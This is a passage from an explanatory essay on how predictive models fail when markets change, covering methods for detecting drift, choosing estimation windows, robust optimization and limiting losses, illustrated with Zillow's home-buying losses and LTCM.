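Buchak and colleagues' data end in 2018, the year Zillow began buying homes, so they mostly describe its competitors. In the July 2022 revision, the researchers decline to speculate about exactly why Zillow expanded as it did, but they argue that conditions in 2021 favored adverse selection. The share of US metropolitan areas where at least half of listed homes found a buyer within 30 days rose from 5 percent in June 2020 to about 67 percent in June 2021. Owners of sound homes then had little reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale. In the researchers' simulation of such a market, about 80 percent of the homes that an iBuyer bought after a good signal about their quality were flawed.

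The simulation does not fit Zillow's experience well. It predicts that iBuyers would buy almost nothing, but Zillow's purchases more than doubled in the third quarter. In the fitted model, hidden flaws cost only $1,490 each to repair, about a twentieth of Zillow's average write-down of $31,000 a home. The model also describes a market in a steady state, so it leaves out errors in forecasting price growth.

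Zillow allegedly used overlays to raise its offers, which could explain why its purchases rose when the model predicts a fall. But higher offers also attract owners of sound homes, which weakens adverse selection. In the first example, the company overpays by 7.3 percent after it raises its offers. Selection accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that, and the decision to pay more accounts for the other 7.

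Seru told Kiger that Zillow had bid more than its model recommended for standard homes and had also started buying less standard ones. Selection matters more for homes that are harder to value. If the standard deviation of the errors is 10 percent, the same 7 percent increase leads to an overpayment of 9.9 percent, including 2.9 points from selection.

Zillow's February 2021 comparison of refused offers with later sale prices suggests that adverse selection was weak before the largest alleged overlays began. In the first example, refused offers are about 6 percent too low on average, but Zillow reported a difference of less than 1 percent. If that figure is right, most of those owners probably refused for reasons other than a low valuation.

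## Detecting a change while there is time to act

A firm can monitor the inputs to its model, such as the features of homes for sale, and the model's confidence, such as the width of the range around each estimate. Both are available immediately. It can also monitor outcomes, but these may come much later. A fund can price its bonds every day, whereas an iBuyer has to wait until it resells a home to see the outcome.

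A monitor has to detect a change while data are still arriving, unlike a retrospective break test, which searches a complete record. It usually raises an alarm when a statistic crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. One common version starts from the similarity of two cases, here homes with floor areas x and x′:

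similarity = e^(−(x − x′)² / σ)

Similarity is 1 for homes of equal size and approaches 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by σ. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then:

MMD² = average similarity of two old homes + average similarity of two new homes − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new home

Suppose the old homes have 100 and 120 square meters, the new ones have 140 and 160, and σ is 1,600. Similarity is 0.78 within each pair and averages 0.405 between old and new homes, so MMD² is about 0.75. To judge whether that is large, the analyst shuffles the homes between the two groups and recalculates MMD². The real grouping gives the largest value, but four homes can form two pairs in only three ways, so this would happen by chance one time in three. With hundreds of homes, there are enough groupings for a convincing test.

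Another version trains a second model on half of the data to tell old cases from new ones, then counts its correct answers on the other half. If it correctly classifies 116 of 200 homes, 100 from the old data and 100 from the new, the analyst can be fairly confident that the inputs have changed, because guessing would do that well only about 1.4 percent of the time.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an early comparison of these tests on two sets of images. They altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a change, at a 5 percent significance level:

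| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier's confidence in each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Old and new images, using a second model | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, using MMD | 28% | 55% | Not tested |

The classifier's confidence was the best signal of a change overall. With 1,000 images, a method using this signal detected 96 percent of large changes but only 40 percent of small ones.

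A model can remain accurate even when a test detects a change in its inputs. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, but it did not harm the classifier. The difference arose partly because people had drawn the sixes in the two sets at slightly different angles.

### Why inputs cannot reveal a concept shift

Imagine two housing markets in which the same mix of homes comes up for sale as before. In one, buyers pay what they used to. In the other, they pay a fifth less for every home. A monitor that uses only inputs receives data with the same distribution in both markets, so it must raise an alarm equally often:

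P(alarm, given lower prices) = P(alarm, given no change)

If the firm limits the probability of a false alarm to 5 percent, the monitor also has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting the fall in prices. More data or a better test cannot raise that chance. The same limit applies to monitoring the model's confidence, because the model calculates its confidence from the inputs.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) introduced known changes into seven real datasets and scored each detector from 0 to 1, combining the share of changes it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. One detector that used only inputs scored 0.98 when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns, but 0 when they relabeled outcomes and left the inputs alone.

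A concept shift often comes with a change in inputs. For example, a housing slowdown may bring more homes onto the market, and an input test could detect that. But the firm would then be relying on a link between listings and prices that the test cannot check.

A firm can also miss a change if it looks only at average outcomes. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compares American mortgages from 2006 and 2010. The default rate fell from 2.88 to 0.58 percent, mainly because banks had stopped lending to the riskiest applicants. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it fell from 6.36 to 2.77 percent. But a model fitted to the 2006 loans predicted 2.4 percent for that group in 2010, so these borrowers were riskier than borrowers with similar records had been in 2006. A firm can detect this kind of change only if it monitors forecast errors, preferably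 for separate groups.

### A running total of forecast errors

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from the 1950s, detects a lasting change in the average forecast error:

1. Start with a total S of 0.
2. When an outcome arrives, subtract the usual average error from the new error and divide by the usual standard deviation. Call the result z.
3. Replace S with S + z − k, or with 0 if that is negative.
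4. Raise an alarm if S is greater than h.

The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the shift the analyst most wants to detect, so the common choice of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A second total, with −z in place of z, detects shifts in the other direction.

With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a series of errors might look like this:

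| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

The eighth observation triggers an alarm, although no single error was larger than 2.1 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm only when one observation is more than three standard deviations from the average, would have missed this change. JMP, which makes statistics software, gives the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm:

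| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 82 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |

A fund that prices its positions daily collects 10 observations in two weeks and gets a false alarm about once every 22 months. But if it monitors 100 unrelated spreads, it gets a false alarm about once a week.

Homes sold at the same time share the same market, so the errors in their estimated prices are not independent. Even though an iBuyer with thousands of homes could collect ten resale prices in a day, it is safer to treat each month's average error as one observation. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 10 months to detect, and larger shifts take less time. Suppose the monthly average has a standard deviation of 2 percent and the company's resale estimates become 5 percent too high. That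 is a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, so the total rises by about 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 a month and passes 5 in the third month.

The company also has to wait for the first affected homes to sell. If that takes four months, the alarm comes about seven months after the company began to overpay. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured the effect of such a lag in simulated data. A detector that needed 1,300 cases to find a concept shift took 2,300 when outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

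### Limiting the chance of a false alarm

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas a conformal test martingale limits the probability of ever raising one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the method as a gambling game.

Each time an outcome arrives, the analyst calculates p, the share of errors so far that are at least as large as the latest error, breaking ties at random. If the distribution has not changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that p will be small, and each round multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair.

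The analyst raises an alarm if the gambler reaches $100. In a fair game, the chance of ever doing so is at most 1 in 100, because with a higher chance, a gambler who planned to stop at $100 could expect to finish with more than the original dollar. If a change makes the errors so large that p is 0.04 every time, the money grows by 46 percent with each observation and passes $100 after 13.

The method does not assume a normal distribution, which is useful when losses have heavy tails. But it uses only the rank of each error, so a loss of ten standard deviations counts no more than any other record loss. With this bet, the money can grow by at most half each round, so an alarm takes at least 12 observations however severe the losses are.

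The gambler also tends to lose money during a long calm period and has to win it back after a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the calm period. Their method starts a new gambler at every observation and combines the results. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of that length, which they prove is the best possible rate for late changes. In one simulation, the new method detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

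They also give a version that, like CUSUM, controls the average time between false alarms. For a long time γ between false alarms, its delay is roughly:

delay = ln(γ) / D

D measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one, and is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation in normal data. When γ is 465, the formula gives about 12 observations. This is close to the CUSUM figure, although the method can be used without knowing either distribution in advance.

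These guarantees assume independent observations, but large price movements tend to follow one another. A few turbulent weeks could therefore trigger an alarm even if the market's underlying parameters had not changed.

Prinster and colleagues also reweight the old data, so that a harmless change in the mix of inputs need not cause an alarm. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1 percent, their method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect a concept shift in datasets on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, respectively. A method that tracked how often outcomes fell outside the predicted range took 537 to 803. With one observation per trading day, even the faster method would take five to nine months.

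### Recent experiments

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors, tuning each one on datasets other than the one used to evaluate it. The table gives results for four of them when the researchers gradually relabeled one type of outcome:

| Detector | Changes detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 54% | 23% |
| CUSUM | 11% | 8% |
| GMA | 100% | 8% |

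SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent overall, but about three-quarters of their alarms in this test were false. GMA, a moving average, found every change only because it raised alarms so often. All the detectors that used outcomes received them immediately, an advantage no iBuyer has. The original data had also been shuffled to remove earlier changes, so the results do not show how the detectors handle runs of turbulent days.

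CUSUM did much worse in this test than the textbook figures suggest. Those figures assume a lasting shift in errors whose usual average and standard deviation are known. Here the model kept learning from new outcomes, which probably reduced its errors before CUSUM's running total could build up.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows how much detection depends on the model being monitored. On the same gradually changing data, the CUSUM detector had an average delay of 2,858 observations and missed 60 percent of the changes with one model, compared with 975 observations and 40 percent with another, and 841 observations and 30 percent with a third. In the paper's main test of ten detectors on 16 datasets, none was best by every measure, and gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

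Oda found a similar trade-off in simulations with a single abrupt change. Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 13 percent and missed 5 percent of changes. When Oda raised its threshold until the false alarms stopped, it missed every change of one type. Oda's method checks separately for changes in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It made no errors and detected changes 500 to 1,650 observations after they occurred. But Oda tested it in only 40 runs, so the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 9 percent.

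Breaks in financial series are hard to locate even afterward. Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTS-Agent*, used AI agents to choose and tune break-detection methods. In one test, they joined fragments of data from a structural-break competition run by ADIA Lab, a research institute. Depending on the language model, their agent found between 44 and 67 percent of the breaks to within ten observations, and the same share of its detections were correct. Unlike a fund in the middle of a crisis, the agent had labeled examples of breaks for tuning and could use the data after each break.

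### A threshold for market disruptions

Noguer i Alonso (2025), in *Financial Information Theory*, makes a much stronger claim, that a simple threshold can "correctly identify all major market disruptions." The method sorts a year of daily returns on an S&P 500 fund into 50 bins and compares them with the previous year's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over bins of P × ln(P / Q)

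P is the share of this year's returns in a bin, and Q is the share of last year's. If an analyst uses two bins, one for large losses and one for all other returns, and the share of days with large losses rises from 2 to 10 percent, the divergence is 0.08. In the study, the divergence averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the threshold of two standard deviations above the average is 0.64.

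The divergence rose above 0.9 in the financial crisis of 2008–09 and again in 2020. Noguer i Alonso identifies no other spikes, although the study's list of major events also includes the European debt crisis, the turmoil over China and commodities in 2015–16, and the interest-rate rises after the pandemic. The study describes 2012–2019 as stable, with a divergence typically below 0.3, so the events of 2015–16 apparently did not push it over the threshold. The claim is true only if a disruption has to cross the threshold to count as major.

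The threshold also seems to depend on hindsight. The study applies one average and one standard deviation to the whole period from 2000 to 2025. It calculates both from a long historical window but does not give the window's dates. If the window includes 2008 and 2020, data from those crises helped set the threshold used to identify them, and nobody could have calculated it in 2008.

Year-long windows make the method slow as well. Twenty trading days into a crisis, only 8 percent of the returns in the current window come from the crisis. The study doesn't report how long detection took or how many false alarms occurred. A fairer test would list the disruptions first, set each day's threshold from earlier data only, and count every crossing.

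### What LTCM could have seen

LTCM lost about 15 percent of its capital between the payout and the end of July 1998, or 3.5 of its modeled monthly standard deviations. Even if the whole loss had come in one month, the total on a monthly CUSUM chart would have reached only 3, below the threshold of 5.

A daily chart might have done better, depending on how quickly the losses came. The same loss is about 16 modeled daily standard deviations. Spread evenly over seven months, it is a shift of only 0.11 standard deviations a day, and even a shift of 0.25 takes 139 days to detect on average. But if the whole loss had come within 21 trading days, the chart's total would have reached 16 − 21 × 0.5 = 5.5, just enough for an alarm.

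The loss on August 21 was nearly 15 times the modeled daily standard deviation, so a daily chart would have raised an alarm that evening, when the loss was already obvious to the partners. The chart takes an average of ten trading days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Counted from Russia's default, that delay would have ended on August 31, after the whole of that month's loss.

An earlier warning came from outside the price data. Salomon announced the closure of its American arbitrage desk almost six weeks before the default, when LTCM could still have sold some positions in calmer markets. The announcement was a reason for the partners to test what would happen if their competitors sold, although they could not have learned from it how far spreads would widen.

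### What Zillow could have seen

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought an average of 105 homes a day. At the average write-down of $31,000 a home, each week of delay cost about $23 million. Its own resale prices were the most complete evidence of a problem, but they were also the last to arrive:

| Evidence | When it was available | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the offer and the original valuation | On the day of the offer | The alleged overlays |
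| Prices of homes that other people sold | When those sales closed | Slower price growth |
| Zillow's asking prices | After renovation | Homes listed for less than Zillow had paid |
| Homes still unsold after 60 or 90 days | Two to three months after listing | Asking prices that were too high |
| Zillow's resale prices | Often three to six months after purchase | The combined effect of all causes |

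Zillow could have detected a slowdown quickly from other people's home sales. If the errors on individual sales are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the average error over 1,000 sales has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percent. A fall of one percentage point in monthly price growth would stand out after a single month. Zillow could not have detected adverse selection or the overlays from these sales, because it had not bought the homes.

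Most homes bought in July, when the overlays had allegedly reached their full size, would have resold in October or later. Zillow stopped signing new contracts on October 18, so monitoring only resale prices could hardly have prevented the third-quarter purchases.

Zillow did not need a statistical test to detect the overlays, because its managers had allegedly chosen them. The company could have compared the original valuation with the offer on every home. The analysts who allegedly complained about the prices had already noticed the gap.

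## Training and adapting models for changed conditions

Once a firm detects a change, it can retrain its model on recent data. It can also prepare in advance by training the model for a range of possible changes or by limiting how much the firm can lose when the model is wrong. Importance weighting corrects only for a changed mix of cases, so a firm needs other methods for a concept shift or a structural break.

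### How much old data to keep

Soon after a break, a firm has few observations from the new period. Estimates based on those alone are noisy, but adding older observations biases them toward the old conditions. Suppose the average of a spread has shifted by one standard deviation and the firm has four observations since then. If it averages these with m older ones, the expected squared error, in squared standard deviations, is:

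(m / (4 + m))² + 1 / (4 + m)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance:

| Older observations | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Adding one older observation reduces the error slightly, but adding four increases it. If the shift were half as large, adding four would be best and would reduce the error to 0.19. If the shift were twice as large, adding even one would increase the error to 0.36.

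Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved a general version for regressions whose inputs are independent of the errors. The best share of old data is higher if the break is small, if few observations have arrived since, or if the noise increased at the break. If the standard deviation in the example also doubled at the break, the four new observations alone would give an error of 1. Adding four old ones would reduce it to 0.56, because the old ones are less noisy.

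This applies only to estimates of an average. Calm months give little information about the volatility of a crisis, and Pesaran and Timmermann point out that the expected size of forecast errors should be estimated from the new period's data. A fund might therefore use several years of data to estimate a spread's average but only recent weeks to estimate its standard deviation.

In practice, the firm knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest testing several windows on recent data and using the best one. This may work well after a large, clear break, but averaging the forecasts from several windows is likely to work better after a smaller one.

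Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose how much past data to use for each forecast of value-at-risk. They compare the estimate from a long window of data with those from shorter windows, testing both on only the recent data in the shorter window. They reject the long window if it does clearly worse in any comparison, and use the longest window that passes. To decide what counts as clearly worse, they resample the recent data many times and measure how much the estimate varies by chance.

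They tested this on simulated data with abrupt breaks. The table gives the average squared error of the value-at-risk estimates:

| Data used | One break in the mean | Two breaks in the mean | Two breaks in the mean and volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Last 250 observations | 0.028 | 0.156 | 0.059 |
| Last 750 observations | 0.071 | 0.393 | 0.143 |
| All observations | 0.125 | 0.503 | 0.287 |

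The breaks were large, which makes them easier to find. On real market data, the adaptive windows also responded faster to the crises of 2008 and 2020 than fixed windows, which reacted with substantial delays.

A short window lets a model react quickly, but it drops old crises as well as old calm periods. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that short windows drawn from calm years understated the risk before the 2008 crisis, and concludes that no fully satisfactory way to choose a window seems to exist. Bank regulators partly avoid the problem by requiring a stress period, which keeps a bad year in the calculation however long ago it was. According to Li and colleagues, the rules require at least 250 observations, plus 12 months of stressed data for estimates of expected shortfall, the average loss beyond value-at-risk.

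A firm can also keep its old model and add a correction. Lesnik and Schäfer did this for the mortgage model fitted to 2006 loans, using 15 simple rules and a constant. Managers can see from the rules which borrowers the old model had judged too favorably. But the correction is fitted to the difference between the old model's scores and those of a fully retrained one, so the firm still needs enough new data to retrain.

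### Planning for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to choose a decision, or a model's parameters, before anyone knows how the distribution will change. The firm defines an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the one it has estimated. It then solves:

minimize over x: the maximum over Q in the set of E_Q[cost(x, Y)]

Here x is the decision, Y the unknown outcome and Q a possible distribution of Y. For each decision, the firm finds the highest expected cost under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the decision for which that cost is lowest.

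Suppose a fund can take a large position, a small one or none. It estimates a 2 percent chance of a crisis each month. The large position loses disproportionately more in a crisis because it is harder to sell. Results are in millions of dollars a month:

| Position | Calm month | Crisis month | Expected profit at a 2% crisis risk | Lowest expected profit if the risk is 2–10% | Lowest expected profit if the risk is 2–20% |
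|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +2 | −20 | 1.56 | −0.20 | −2.40 |
| Small | +1 | −6 | 0.86 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fund that trusts its estimate takes the large position. If it allows for a risk of up to 10 percent, it takes the small one, and if it allows for 20 percent, it doesn't trade at all. If the risk is actually 2 percent, the fund gives up $0.7 million a month by taking the small position and $1.56 million a month by not trading. According to *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015), allowing for a very large set of possibilities can lead to decisions that are too conservative to be practical.

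Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that, for small sets, the method trades expected cost against sensitivity to errors in the distribution. How to measure sensitivity depends on the kind of set. If the set limits how much probability can move from one outcome to another, sensitivity is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the example, the gap is $22 million for the large position and $7 million for the small one, so each extra percentage point of crisis risk raises expected cost by $0.22 million and $0.07 million respectively. Gotoh and colleagues recommend comparing expected cost and sensitivity for sets of several sizes, rather than setting the size by a conventional confidence level such as 95 percent.

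Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects only against the distributions in the set it is given. In many common sets, every distribution assigns zero probability to outcomes that the original estimate rules out. If a fund builds such a set from returns in calm months, the worst-case distribution can only make the worst of those months more frequent. Other sets allow new outcomes, but the modeler has to decide how far these may lie from the old ones.

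There is little evidence that DRO helps on real tabular data. The August 2025 revision of the study by Liu and colleagues covers 45 methods and 172 pairs of old and new distributions. Robust methods, including DRO, still did no better than ordinary ones. Model class and settings affected accuracy more than the type or size of the uncertainty set.

### Relations that hold in several environments

In invariant prediction, a model builder divides past data into environments, such as cities or periods, and looks for relations between the inputs and the outcome that are the same in all of them. These relations may reflect what causes the outcome, so they may also hold in a new environment. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), in the original procedure the builder tests whether each set of inputs has a stable relation to the outcome, and keeps only the inputs that appear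 in every set that passes.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) extends the idea to features that a computer constructs from the raw inputs:

minimize the average error over all environments, provided that the same final model is the best one in each environment, given the features

If the environments are all alike, every correlation looks stable, including accidental ones. Even two different environments may not be enough. Suppose a company predicts whether a home will sell within 30 days from how often people view and save its listing. The table shows how far fast-selling homes score above the midpoint between fast and slow sellers, after adjusting both signals to the same scale:

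| City | Views | Saves | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Views and saves each have a different relation to sales in cities A and B, but their sum has the same relation in both if the noise is also the same. A model builder with data from only these two cities would conclude that the sum is reliable. In C, homes that nobody buys get many views and saves, so predictions based on the sum are wrong. With data from all three cities, the model builder would find that no combination of the two signals is stable.

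In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that, in general, IRM for linear models needs more environments than independent unstable features, so two signals require at least three cities. With fewer, it relies on the unstable features. For nonlinear models, they show that IRM can fail if the new environment is too different from the old ones, which is the situation it was designed for.

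Dividing the data more finely creates more environments but leaves fewer cases in each, as *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out. Five calm years divided into 60 months also still contain no crisis. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) proves that one version of the method becomes more reliable with more data and with greater differences between environments.

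How many environments are needed depends heavily on the assumptions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two environments besides the original can be enough to identify which variables cause which, if certain mechanisms stay the same. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs cases where a common version of IRM predicts worse in new environments than ordinary training does, even with an unlimited number of training environments.

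These methods all assume that some useful relationship has stayed the same. If buyers start paying less for every kind of home, selecting inputs cannot reveal the new price level.

Even where causes are stable, using only causal inputs may discard useful information. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all the available inputs were more accurate than those limited to likely causes, both in the original setting and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between settings. The noncausal relations may have been stable enough in these datasets to remain useful, so the result does not rule out a case like city C.

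### Robustness benchmarks

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already found that specialized training methods offered little advantage on images. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on all the training data together. When they tuned it as carefully as the specialized methods, it performed as well.

Three later benchmarks tested models on more realistic changes. WILDS (2021) includes medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. Wild-Time (2022) focuses on changes over time, for example in news articles and patient records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, in areas including finance and health care, where the test data differ from the training data.

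The model that was most accurate on old data is not always the best choice for new data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023 conference version) compared many models' accuracy before and after each shift. Accuracy on the old data explained 84 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new data when only the mix of ages in Californian income data changed, but only 19 percent when the data changed from California to Puerto Rico, where concept shift dominated.

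### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN takes a table of past cases and predicts the outcomes of new ones without further fitting. TabPFN's developers trained it on a huge number of simulated tables. *TabPFN* (2025), an assessment by statisticians, found that the model could sometimes beat specialized methods under covariate shift.

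The simulations can also include concept shift. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) was trained on simulated tables in which the relations between variables changed over time, so that it could learn to continue such trends. This training prepares it only for changes that resemble the simulated ones. Raman and colleagues warn that training on synthetic data can build the simulator's assumptions into a model, and that later training on real data may not remove them.

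*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that the number of columns in a table mattered much more than the number of rows in determining how useful the table was for training a model that would later work on other tables. This fits the earlier finding that missing variables cause many concept shifts, although the study tested transfer to new tables, not changes in the economy.

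Another approach is to write each record as text and use a language model to convert it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can carry general knowledge about things such as places and occupations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) found that this can help a model adapt to a concept shift when a few outcomes from the new setting are available. But *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports that models trained on embeddings of uncurated tables can end up giving nearly every case the same prediction.

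In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) used time-series foundation models to forecast daily stock returns. Models trained from the start on financial data did much better than general-purpose models, which did poorly even after further training on financial data.

Large language models face a similar problem with events after their training data end. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated forecasting questions from daily news and found that models became less accurate as their training data aged. Giving the models recent articles could improve their answers, but accuracy still declined over time. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those tested and can search for current information, such as last week's house prices, but they still have to predict future prices.

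Larger models and broader training data help when new cases resemble something in that data, or when a model can adapt from a few new outcomes. However, a model cannot learn a relation from data collected before that relation existed. Raman and colleagues also argue that larger models may predict common conditions better without correcting errors about the rare, extreme conditions that matter most to a fund's survival.

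### Simple and complex models under economic change

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple models are safer when conditions change. The main financial evidence comes from LendingClub, an American company that arranged personal loans online. Lukas fitted models to 75,088 loans from 2011–12 and tested them on loans from 2013–14 and 2015–16. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen defaulted loan as riskier than a randomly chosen repaid one, so guessing scores 0.5.

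The most complex model, a neural network called FT-Transformer, had the highest initial score, 0.720, but lost 0.039 by 2015–16. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, lost 0.020. A logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of eight inputs, gained 0.020.

In their worst periods, the neural network and the logistic regression scored almost the same, at 0.671 and 0.674. By 2015–16 the logistic regression was ahead. Its initial score was at least 0.674, so its final score was at least 0.694, compared with 0.681 for the neural network.

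Economic change may not explain all of the neural network's drop in score. Lukas describes no held-out loans from 2011–12, so the models seem to have been scored initially on the same loans they were fitted to. A complex model can partly memorize those loans, and its score would then fall on new ones even if the economy hadn't changed. One of the simple model's inputs is the interest rate, which partly reflects LendingClub's own estimate of risk, so better pricing by LendingClub could explain why that model ranked later loans more accurately.

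Census data on income give the opposite result. When Lukas trained models on men and tested them on women, a neural network's score rose by 0.025 while a logistic regression's fell by 0.017. The data are from 1994, and the shift is between groups of people rather than periods, but the result shows that more complex models are not always more fragile.

A model that loses less accuracy when conditions change can still be the less accurate model. On hospital records, a neural network's score for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while a simple model's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because it was more stable, but the neural network was still more accurate in the later period. Lukas also proposes a more useful rule, which is to adopt the complex model only if it does significantly better on data from changed conditions.

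### Stress tests, limits and spare capital

A firm can also limit the damage from a wrong model without knowing how it will be wrong. In a reverse stress test, managers start with the firm's failure and work back to the combinations of losses that could cause it. This should supplement tests that begin with specific events, as LTCM's did, or replay past crises, because past crises are an incomplete guide to future ones.

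The result can determine how much capital to hold. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, could lose $3 in a crisis, and has lenders who will cut off credit if its leverage exceeds 30 to 1. After the loss it has $97 of assets and needs at least $3.23 of capital, so it must start with $6.23, or leverage of about 16 to 1. If it starts at 25 to 1, it ends with $1 of capital and leverage of 97 to 1. The safer fund earns less on its capital in normal times, since a gain of half a percent on assets increases its capital by 8 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

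For an iBuyer, the most useful limit may be on the number of homes it has bought but not yet resold, because it does not yet know whether it overpaid for them. If the company can afford to lose $100 million and could overpay by 10 percent on homes worth $400,000, it should hold no more than 2,500 of them. It can raise the limit as resale results arrive. The limit would also restrict growth. If Zillow had bought only as many homes in the third quarter of 2021 as in the second, it would have bought 5,875 fewer. At the average write-down per home, that would have saved about $180 million.

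If these limits cost too much, a firm can sometimes change its contracts. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a retailer that pays for the right to return unsold stock, which makes its profit less sensitive to errors in forecasting demand. An iBuyer could pay investors to commit to buying some of its homes at a set price, and a fund could borrow for longer terms. This protection works only if the other party can pay in a crisis.

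### When people should override a model

People can correct a lagging model if they know something not yet in its data. Zillow stopped buying homes when the pandemic began, before its resale prices could have shown the effect. This override reduced the company's exposure, so if it had been a mistake, Zillow would mainly have lost business. Overrides that increase exposure, such as Zillow's alleged overlays, are riskier and need stronger evidence.

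Even a justified override can become harmful once retraining corrects the same error. Suppose a model misses recent price growth and values a home at $400,000 when it will resell for $416,000. Adding 4 percent corrects the estimate. After retraining, the model values the home at $416,000, so if managers keep adding 4 percent, the estimate becomes about $433,000. Each override should therefore have a stated reason and an end date, and the company should compare the results with and without it.

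If the model's price is the only limit on what the company pays, overriding it removes that limit. When managers raise offers to meet a purchase target, the target in effect sets the price, and the company can overpay even if the model's valuations are accurate. To prevent this, the company needs a limit that the people responsible for the target cannot change.

Lukas proposes running a simple model alongside the complex one and automatically halting the system if their outputs differ too much. An iBuyer could similarly halt purchases when its final offers rise too far above the original valuations. But two models fitted to the same old data can both miss a change, and a strict check would also block a justified override.

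A limit on unsold homes limits losses even if both models and the managers are wrong. With a limit of 2,500, the outdated 4 percent addition would cost the company about $42 million if every owner received the full amount. Without a limit, the cost would depend on how many homes the company could buy before it saw the first resale prices.
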